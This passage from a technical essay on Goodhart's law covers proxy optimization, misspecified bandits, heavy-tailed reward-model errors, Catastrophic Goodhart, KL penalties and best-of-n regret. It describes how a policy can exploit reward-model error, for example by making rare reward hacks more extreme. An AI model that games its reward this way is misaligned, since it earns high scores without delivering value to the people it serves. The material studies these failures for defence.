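Another method needs no such assumption. The agent obtains two independent scores for each option, then uses one to choose and the other to predict the value of its choice. The prediction is unbiased, but choosing with only part of the information can increase regret. Berman and colleagues compared such corrections in simulations and found that a version of the two-score method gave the least biased predictions when the options were similar. To minimize regret, however, they recommend using the uncorrected scores whenever the options differ at all, because regret depends only on which option the agent picks.

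### Plans made of steps

Enormous option sets usually come from plans with many steps. An agent that can choose among k actions at each of H steps has kᴴ plans, so ln n becomes H ln k. If every plan had an independent error, the largest error would be about σ√(2H ln k). With ten actions per step, going from 6 steps to 24 raises the number of plans from a million to 10²⁴ but only doubles the largest error, from about 5.3σ to 10.5σ.

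More often, a proxy scores each action separately and adds up the scores, so the errors add up too. If the errors are independent, the agent picks the highest-scoring action at every step, and its regret over H steps is H times that of a single choice among k actions. With the same spreads as before, ten actions and six steps give an average regret of 0.97. This is nearly double the 0.51 for a million separate options, because a sum of six errors has a wider spread than one error. But the best plan is worth 9.2 on average, so the agent again loses about 11%.

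If the same ten actions are available at every step with the same scores, the agent repeats one action six times. Its average regret is still 0.97, but good and bad choices no longer offset each other, so an agent that overrates one poor action takes the same loss six times.

### When errors share a cause

Smith and Winkler expected the errors in the estimates for different alternatives to share causes. For example, every plan for developing an oil field may depend on one estimate of the amount of oil. They illustrated the effect with two equally good alternatives, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by 1. Independent errors produce an average disappointment of 0.5. The average falls to zero if both errors always go the same way, and rises to 1 if they always go opposite ways.

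Suppose the errors still have a spread of 0.5, but three quarters of their variance comes from a cause that shifts every score equally. That shift doesn't change which option scores highest, so only the remaining errors, with a spread of 0.25, can affect the agent's choice. Regret among a million options falls from 0.51 to 0.15.

A source of error that affects only some options can increase regret much more than independent errors do. Suppose 100 of the million options have a feature that adds 4 to their proxy scores and nothing to their true utility. The agent now almost always picks one of the 100, and its average regret rises to about 2.6, because the best of 100 options is much worse than the best of a million. The average error over all the options barely changes, from 0.500 to 0.502.

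Designers might hope to remove errors by averaging several proxies, but this works only for errors that the proxies don't share. If k proxies have errors on the same option with a correlation of ρ, Arbuzov's formula gives the variance of their average as a share of one proxy's variance:

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

Averaging twelve proxies with independent errors would reduce the regret among a million options from 0.51 to 0.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, regret falls only to 0.47. Arbuzov applies the formula to panels of human judges and panels of language models, and argues that judges trained in similar ways share much of their bias.

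### Utilities learned from features

Shared errors are hard to avoid when an agent learns its utility function, because it has to extrapolate from a few judged options to many others. A simple method describes each option by d numbers, its features, and predicts its utility as a weighted sum of them. This sum is rarely exact, so let the misfit ε be the uniform error of the best possible weights. An agent that knew those weights would have a regret of at most 2ε. Suppose instead that it must estimate them by asking for the true utility of a limited number of options.

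A small misfit on each queried option can become a large error on an option the agent hasn't queried. Suppose there are d = 10,000 features, and for each one the agent queries an option that has that feature at full strength and none of the others. If each of these options is ε better than the best weights predict, the agent overestimates every weight by ε. An unqueried option with a strength of 0.01 on all 10,000 features has a feature vector of the same length as the others, but the agent overrates it by about 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε, which is ε√d.

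Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a careful choice of queries prevents anything much worse. The agent needs at most about 4d ln ln d + 16 queries. A least-squares prediction for any other option is a combination of the queried utilities, and for well-chosen queries, the sizes of its coefficients add up to at most √(2d). The misfits can therefore contribute at most ε√(2d) to the prediction. The unqueried option's own misfit adds up to ε more, and the three-line proof then doubles the total:

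$$\text{regret} \le 2\varepsilon\big(1+\sqrt{2d}\big)$$

For d = 10,000, this takes about 89,000 queries and guarantees a regret of at most 285ε, where ε is the misfit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a misfit of 0.001 allows a regret of up to 0.285, and a misfit above about 0.0035 pushes the bound past 1, where it no longer limits the regret.

Better queries can't avoid the amplification in general. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, devised the argument, which Lattimore and colleagues adapted to single choices. Suppose one option out of k is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The agent has no way to find the good option except by trying them, which takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average. Now add features that look helpful but aren't:

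1. In d dimensions there is room for k vectors of length 1 that are all nearly at right angles to one another, with dot products between −ε and ε, as long as d is at least 8 ln k/ε². Give each option one of these vectors as its features.
2. Use the good option's own vector as the weights. The weighted sum is then 1 for the good option and within ε of 0 for every other, so the misfit is at most ε.
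3. This works whichever option is the good one, so the features contain no information about which one it is. The agent still has to search one option at a time.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, there is room for about 268,000 options. Finding the good one takes about 134,000 queries on average, and an agent that stops before finding it loses 1, or ten times the misfit. To guarantee a loss below five times the misfit, an agent facing a large enough set of options could need more than 10²¹ queries. The upper bound allows a loss of 285 times the misfit, far more than the tenfold loss in this example, but both grow in proportion to √d, apart from logarithmic factors.

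Du and colleagues' original version was a tree of decisions with two actions at each step and a reward at only one of the final positions. Eighteen steps lead to 262,144 final positions, and the 10,000 features above are enough for that many. Knowing exactly where every action leads doesn't help the agent, because the utilities are all it lacks. The search grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the number of features needed grows only linearly, because it grows with ln k.

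Features can still be useful. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, note that the construction uses features generated without knowledge of the utilities, and that it needs ε√d to be large, at least 10.5 for a million options. They prove that when ε√d is at most 0.01, an agent can efficiently find an option within 0.25 of the best. A few features that fit the utilities that closely must be informative about them.

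Lattimore and colleagues note that if the agent only has to predict the utilities of options drawn from the same distribution as its training examples, then given enough data its mean squared error approaches about ε², with no factor of d. As with the crash at the junction, a rare overrated option hardly affects this average, but an agent that maximizes its predictions still picks it.

Extra structure can reduce the amplification. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, show that if only s of the d features matter, an agent can keep its regret within a constant multiple of ε. But the number of queries grows roughly as (d/ε)ˢ, which quickly becomes impractical. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study kernel methods, which predict an option's utility from those of similar options.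 For a large class of these methods, the amplification grows only as a logarithm or a power of a logarithm, because a misfit in one region has little effect on distant predictions.

Many of these methods also require an upper limit on how large the misfit could be. According to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), without such a limit, an agent that knows only that its linear model is wrong is effectively no better off than one with no model.

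### Poor fits that still give good choices

All these guarantees cover the worst case, and a model can be badly wrong about utilities but still identify the best option. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two options worth 20 and 18. The model has one feature, which equals 3 for the better option and 1 for the other, so it always predicts that the better option is worth three times as much. Whatever weight the model gives this feature, its prediction for at least one option is off by at least 8.5, over four times the gap of 2 between the options. Yet whatever mixture of observations the agent fits, its estimated weight is between 6.7 and 18, so it always prefers the better option and has no regret.

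The model succeeds because its features happen to favour the right option, and it would choose wrongly every time if the two utilities were swapped. Banerjee and Gopalan define a "robust observation region", the set of true utilities for which the fitted model picks the best option regardless of how often the agent has tried each one. For linear models with d features, they show how to check whether the true utilities lie in this region by fitting the weights exactly to every suitable set of d options. The check requires the true utilities of all the options, so we can use it to explain why a poor model worked but not to show in advance that a new one will.

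*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a condition that allows large errors on bad options. An option's error may be at most ρ times its shortfall from the best option, for some ρ below 1. No worse option can then score as high as the best one. For example, if three options are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and ρ is 0.7, the errors can be at most 0, 0.07 and 0.56. The highest possible scores are 1.0, 0.97 and 0.76, so an agent maximizing the proxy has no regret. With ε = 0.56, the 2ε bound would allow a regret of 1.12, which is more than the best option is worth.

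Adding 0.05 to every score changes no choice and lets the blurred proxy at the junction meet this condition with ρ = 0.5. The spiked proxy fails it because the crash has an error of 1.0 and a shortfall of only 0.9. Accuracy therefore matters most among the best options, and a bad option can have a large error as long as it is smaller than the option's shortfall.

The condition is stricter for an agent that has to learn the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but only if ρ is at most of the order of 1/√d. With 10,000 features, that is about 0.01, so the error could be no more than about 0.01 even for an option that falls short of the best by the whole scale.

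## Why the tail of the error decides the outcome

With normally distributed utilities and errors, an agent that searched a million options lost only about 11% of its possible gain, so a wider search was worthwhile. Errors with the same average size but a different distribution can make extra search useless, or even harmful enough that the agent does no better than choosing at random. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

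### Three errors of the same size

Write X for the error, so that Û = U + X. Suppose the true utilities have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is independent of them, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Let φ be the density of the true utilities and f the density of the errors. The density of options with proxy score t is then

$$p(t) = \int \varphi(u)\, f(t-u)\, du$$

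Since φ′(u) = −u·φ(u), differentiating p gives the average true utility of the options that score t:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \hat U = t] = -\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

The right-hand side is the proportional rate at which options become rarer as the score rises. This rate keeps increasing with normal errors, approaches a constant with an exponential tail, and falls towards zero with a power-law tail. The table compares a normal error, a two-sided exponential error, and an error with density proportional to 1/(1 + 4x²)².

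| Proxy score | True utility, normal error | True utility, exponential error | True utility, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.24 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 2.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 2.83 | 0.42 |

As the agent selects options with higher scores, true utility keeps rising in the first case, stalls in the second, and rises and then falls in the third. Fewer than one option in 200 scores above 3 with any of these errors, so it would be hard to distinguish the three proxies by testing a few hundred options.

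A score of 10 can combine true utility and error in many ways. With normal errors, the most likely split is 8 points of true utility and 2 of error. With the power-law error, a mediocre option with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as an option with 5 points of each, because a single very large error is much more common than a very good option that also has a large error.

### A huge score for almost no KL divergence

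Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalize KL divergence from the base model, hoping to keep the model where the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, so a power law is heavy-tailed and an exponential is not.

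Their first theorem says that if the proxy scores of the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged.
2. The average score rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores at least t.
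3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(Û > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

The next table shows the divergence when c = 10. This value of c raises the average score by about 10 or more in every cell. For the power law, the chance that the base model's score exceeds t is t⁻³.

| Threshold | Outputs above it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail | KL, normal tail |
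|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000, so it can hardly be more useful than the base model. The second theorem shows that if true utility is light-tailed, its expected value must approach the base model's as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more true utility than the base model had "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization adds no true utility, not that it reduces it. In a comment, someone who co-wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post with an earlier version of some of these results, compares the term to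 catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task loses an old one.

A third theorem extends the construction to language models. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore choose the probabilities of whole texts and then find the token-by-token policy that produces them.

No KL penalty is strong enough to prevent this. For any given policy, some policy of this kind has a better penalized score, so no best policy exists. But the theorems don't show that training would find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, which might allow true utility to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. A model could then raise its score by making rare reward hacks more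 extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

### What light tails guarantee

If the true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises expected true utility without limit. The Boltzmann formula shows why. The best policy multiplies the probability of each option by

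$$e^{k\hat U} = e^{kU}\, e^{kX}$$

where k is 1 divided by the penalty weight. Since X is independent of U, the factor e^(kX) doesn't affect how U is distributed among the agent's choices. The agent therefore gets exactly the true utility it would have got by optimizing U directly with the same k. With the normal distributions above, that is an average of k. The error only raises the divergence, from 0.5k² nats to 0.625k², so reaching an average of 4 takes 10 nats instead of 8.

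This argument works only if the average of e^(kX) is finite. For normal errors, it is finite for every k. For the exponential error, it is finite only up to k = 2.83, which is where true utility stalled in the first table. Unlimited growth is therefore guaranteed only if the tails are thinner than exponential. For a heavy-tailed error, the average is infinite for every positive k.

Kwa and colleagues also proved parallel results for an agent that accepts any option with a score above a threshold t, again assuming that the error and true utility are independent. If the tail of the error X shrinks so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero, raising the threshold raises expected true utility without limit, provided true utility has no upper bound. If the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and true utility has a sufficiently thinner tail, expected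 true utility approaches its average over all options as t rises. The proof divides the options above the threshold by their true utility. Options with extreme true utility are too rare to matter, and so are those that combine fairly high utility with a large error. Nearly all the rest have ordinary true utility and an enormous error. For errors that large, the tail falls so slowly that slightly higher true utility barely improves an option's chance of passing the threshold.

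### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. They then plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which should stabilize if the tail is a power law.

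The small model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on text generated by Llama. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results on Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

Random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly, using 1,000 steps of an algorithm designed to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average output, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. A policy could raise the score far more at the same divergence by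 producing only the top-scoring 1 in about 600,000 of Llama's own outputs.

This is fairly good evidence that the hacks described in the theorem were not available for these two models, at least to a search of that strength. It isn't conclusive, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and the tests measured scores rather than errors. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but the two can differ if extreme errors and extreme utilities cancel out.

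Later measurements have mostly agreed. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took 5,000 samples from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. However, their scores have an upper limit, and "heavy" in their paper means that many responses score close to it. A heavy tail in that sense doesn't allow the easy hacks that the theorem describes.

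Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models, using an index that is positive for power laws and zero for exponential or normal tails. The raw scores gave an index of 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail. But those scores are probabilities that cluster just below 1. After Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale and looked at the top 1%, the index was between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. By Zhou's formula, a fit to the top 5% of 16,000 scores would have a margin of error of about 0.07, so Kwa and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect a strongly heavy tail in the range it covered, though they did not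 fit the tail this way.

### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify failures by the correlation between the proxy and the true goal among the top-scoring options. Under weak Goodhart, this correlation falls to about zero, so optimizing the proxy further is useless. Under strong Goodhart, it becomes negative, so optimizing the proxy further is harmful.

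A power-law error can make the correlation between true utility and score negative among high-scoring options. Suppose an option's score is its true utility plus an error, true utility runs from 0 to 1, and the density of the error falls as x⁻⁴. On average, errors above a high level exceed it by half that level. To score at least 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, so its average score is 15. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, so its average score is 14.5. Among options that score at least 10, the worst therefore have the highest average scores.

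For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that the fraction of options selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. This minimum is about half of all options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious. The power-law proxy in the first table has a correlation of 0.89 with true utility, yet true utility is still rising at the top 0.5%. If the goal has a thicker power-law tail than the error, the correlation among the top options approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter, so the proxy becomes more accurate.

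Correlation is an odd basis for a definition, because with normal errors it also falls to zero, very slowly, while true utility keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore look at where the goal ends up. They call the outcome benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The two papers classify the errors in the first table differently:

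| Error | True utility at ever higher scores | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Exponential | Stalls at 2.83 | Weak | Weak |
| Power law | Peaks, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |

### When the error depends on the true utility

All the guarantees for light tails so far assume that the error is independent of the true utility. Independent light-tailed errors should prevent over-optimization, but other researchers had measured it in language models. Kwa and colleagues therefore doubt that the assumption holds in practice, and they think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

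Even if the error averages zero at every level of true utility, selecting for higher scores can stop raising true utility. In a variant of an example by Kwa and colleagues, an option's score is its true utility plus an error. True utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both true utility and the error have light tails, but nearly all the highest scores belong to options with a true utility of at most 1, so average true utility stops rising as selection gets stronger.

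Reward models show a similar pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, wrong answers had a lower average score than right ones but a larger spread. As the number of candidates n grows, the highest wrong score then rises faster than the highest right score. For normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, the highest wrong score catches up at roughly

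$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2\,(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

With the paper's average figures for a set of school mathematics problems, this formula gives about 22 candidates for one reward model and 125 for another. These numbers are rough because the formula ignores how many of the answers are right, and each problem has its own distributions. But they show that best-of-n can fail at ordinary values of n even without a heavy tail.

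Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out what dependence does when U and X are jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, then among options scoring above a high threshold m, true utility averages about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 for independent errors, 0.73 for c = 0.2 and 0.94 for c = −0.2. A negative covariance helps because an option then needs more true utility to offset an unfavourable error and reach the same score. The outcome stays benign as long as true utility varies more than the error, which the paper assumes. Without that assumption, the multiplier can be negative. For a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less true utility. But an ordinary test would expose such a proxy because it correlates negatively with the goal everywhere.

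Their heavy-tailed example is more worrying. True utility is never negative and averages 1. The error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where true utility is close to zero. Selecting for high scores therefore drives average true utility toward zero, its minimum. At a given score, it falls further when the error has a thinner tail. Among options that score above 100, true utility averages about 0.0001 if the tail falls as x⁻² and 0.00000001 if it falls as x⁻⁴. But scores above 100 are also much rarer with the thinner tail, so an agent that selects the top 0.01% of options gets an average true utility of about 0.0001 in both cases.

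If true utility has no minimum, the loss can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true utility, but a thicker tail at lower levels. Average true utility then falls without limit as selection gets stricter, which no one could predict from the error's mean and variance alone.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated how such an error might arise. In their simulation, a recommender system adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. The proxy calculates the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true value of 56,539, while the one with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986. They acknowledge that this toy model is not compelling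 evidence about real systems.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this work that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish the first claim, because they show that dependence can produce anything from a benign outcome to an unlimited loss, but not which is typical. The second claim is too strong for tasks with checkable answers, where Yano and colleagues can estimate the turning point from the distributions of scores. It is more convincing for goals that nobody can check, because the data for such an estimate don't exist.

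### What bounding the reward repairs

Putting upper and lower bounds on the proxy rules out the hacks in the KL theorem, where a policy gains a large proxy score with almost no KL divergence. If scores run from 0 to 1, raising the average by g requires a divergence of at least 2g² nats. Designers of Atari-playing agents routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

Capping the score can also limit the damage from selection. Suppose the agent in the first table treats all scores above 3 as equal and picks among them at random, much as a quantilizer would. With the power-law error, its choices average 2.07 in true utility, and this doesn't fall as it searches more options. With normal errors, the same cap holds the average at 2.67, but an agent without a cap could do better by searching further. The right cap therefore depends on the tail of the error, which the designer may not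 know.

A smooth squashing function that keeps every score in the same order doesn't change the result of best-of-n, because the same candidate still scores highest. Bounding doesn't correct a wrong ranking either. The spiked proxy at the junction never exceeded 1.0, and Hsu and colleagues observed over-optimization with bounded rewards. Bounding can also introduce a new error where real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

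Another approach is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Rényi divergence penalizes a policy more heavily for making rare outputs much more likely. For the power-law policies in the KL table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 at a threshold of 100 to 18.4 at a threshold of a million, while the KL divergence falls from 1.1 to 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1. Their guarantee doesn't cover power laws, and it limits the proxy reward, so it doesn't ensure that true utility rises.

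## How optimization strength multiplies average error

Designers seldom know how the tail of a proxy's error behaves, but they can usually estimate the average error by testing the proxy on the base model's outputs. At the junction, the spiked proxy had an average error of 0.01 on the signallers' record, but its error on the crash was 1.0, a hundred times as large. The maximum size of this multiplier depends on how far the agent moves from the reference distribution.

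### The coverage inequality

The coverage coefficient C of a policy π is the average, over the policy's own choices, of how much likelier it makes them than the reference distribution does:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

C is 1 when the agent's distribution matches the reference distribution. If the agent draws only from a share q of the reference distribution, each option in that share becomes 1/q times as likely, so C is 1/q.

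Let e(x) be the proxy's error on option x and ε its average error. We can rewrite the expected size of the error under π as a weighted average over the reference distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

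The first root equals √C because averaging the squared ratio over the reference distribution is the same as averaging the ratio itself over π.

An agent that always crashes the trains has a C of 10,000, so its expected error can be at most √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, and its actual expected error equals this limit. For an agent that always sends both trains straight on, C is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 and the limit is 0.013. Increasing the Boltzmann optimizer's parameter k from 10 to 100 raises C from 1.5 to about 6,200 and the limit from 0.012 to 0.79.

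Optimization multiplies average error because it shifts probability toward overrated options. A test on the reference distribution gives rare errors little weight, but the optimized agent encounters them far more often. For example, a proxy with an average error of 0.001 could be perfect on 99% of outputs and overrate the other 1% by 0.1. An agent that picks only from that 1% has a C of 100 and an error of 0.1 every time.

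The three-line proof of the 2ε bound also works here, with policies as the options. If the agent's policy has at least as high an expected proxy score as some comparison policy π*, its regret against π* is at most

$$\big(\sqrt{C_\pi}+\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}\big)\,\varepsilon$$

An agent that picks the highest-scoring policy among those with a coverage coefficient of at most C therefore loses at most 2√C·ε compared with the best of them.

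### Too few candidates or too many

Best-of-n can pick an option only if that option is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the option's reference probability. The C for best-of-n is therefore at most n, and its expected error is at most √n·ε. A smaller n lowers this bound, but the candidates may then all be worse than what the comparison policy would produce.

Huang and colleagues bound that second loss with the help of rejection sampling, a way to imitate one distribution using draws from another. The imitator draws from the reference distribution and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to how much likelier the comparison policy makes it. Best-of-n always scores at least as high on the proxy as whichever of the same n draws the imitator would accept. The imitation fails on only a share of about C·ln(1/ε)/n of the comparison policy's choices, where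 C is now that policy's coverage coefficient. With utilities from 0 to 1, and up to a constant factor,

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The next table sets the constants to 1, with ε = 0.01 and C = 10.

| Candidates n | Falling term | Rising term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
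| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two terms are equal when n is (C·ln(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), or about 277. Huang and colleagues recommend an n of this order. The regret bound is then (C·ε²·ln(1/ε))^(1/3) ≈ 0.17, ignoring the factor of two from adding the terms. By n = 10,000, the bound allows regret as large as the whole scale.

The rising term reflects a real loss, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the proxy is correct except on a share 1/n of outputs, which it overrates by √n·ε. Its average (root-mean-square) error is then exactly ε. If those outputs score slightly above all the others, best-of-n picks one whenever it draws one, which happens about 63% of the time, and the agent then loses about √n·ε. With ε = 0.01 and n = 2,500, the proxy overrates one output in 2,500 by 0.5, and the agent loses about 0.32 on average. Huang and colleagues prove a lower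 bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors, even when the comparison policy has a small C.

For every n, there is provably a problem on which best-of-n loses about ε^(2/3), where ε is the proxy's average error. Cutting this error by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts the loss only by a factor of 100. Choosing n well is also hard in practice, because the point at which extra candidates start to do harm can differ between prompts.

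Best-of-n does better when the comparison policy makes no output more than C times as likely as the reference does. This condition is stricter than an average of C, and it lowers the bound to about √(C·ε²·ln(1/ε)), or 0.07 in the example, with only 46 candidates. The condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers. If a tenth of a model's answers are right, the policy that gives only right answers makes each of them exactly ten times as likely as the model does.

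Another way to limit the damage is to sample among the candidates instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a version that picks each candidate with a probability proportional to an exponential of its score. They find that this reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor. Their error measure has its own adjustable parameter, which moves it from the average error at low settings to the uniform error at high ones. For the spiked proxy, the measure is 0.013, 0.34 and 0.95 at settings of 1, 10 and 100, because the crash barely affects the average but dominates the measure at high settings.

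### The loss that no method can avoid

In the example, some loss is unavoidable however the agent uses the proxy. Suppose a model's outputs fall into ten equally likely groups, and the proxy gives every output the same score, but one group is actually worth 0.032 more than the rest. The proxy is wrong by 0.032 on a tenth of the outputs, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.01. A policy that always chose from the better group would have a C of 10. An agent with only the proxy can't tell which group that is, even with more computing power, so it picks the right one a tenth of the time and loses about 0.03 on average.

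The same construction with C groups gives a loss of nearly √C·ε. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reference distribution and any method, some true utility and proxy with average error ε give the method a regret of at least ¼√C·ε against a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C. Their theorem covers every C from 16 up to the largest the reference distribution allows. For ε = 0.01 and C = 10, √C·ε is about 0.03, roughly a fifth of the 0.17 for best-of-n.

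### What KL divergence controls

Beirami and colleagues proved an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, which is 4.6 nats for n = 277 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. This bound less than doubles while the limit on the error rises from 0.17 to 1.

A limit on KL divergence gives some protection, because the bound already given for bounded scores holds for any bounded quantity. If the quantity has a range of M, a divergence of D nats changes its average by at most M·√(D/2). Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies this bound to the proxy's error, and Aminian and colleagues apply it to the gain in true utility, so a tight limit on KL restricts the benefit of optimization as well as the harm. With a range of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats changes the average by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which rules nothing out, and the upper bound on KL for best-of-n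 passes 2 nats at n = 20.

This protection makes no use of the proxy's average error. At the junction, an agent that always sends both trains straight has the same KL divergence from the signallers, 0.51 nats, as one that crashes the trains 8.8% of the time and otherwise follows the signallers' habits. Their coverage coefficients are 1.7 and 78, so with an average error of 0.01, the coverage inequality limits the error to 0.013 for the first agent and 0.09 for the second, whose actual error is 0.088. If the error is unbounded and heavy-tailed, as in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a limit on KL may give no protection.

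Researchers can prove regret bounds for KL-penalized agents by assuming more about the proxy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that learn a reward function as they act. For single choices, it measures the misfit by its largest value over all situations and actions, a uniform error that a test on typical outputs can't establish.

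### Choosing by a pessimistic estimate

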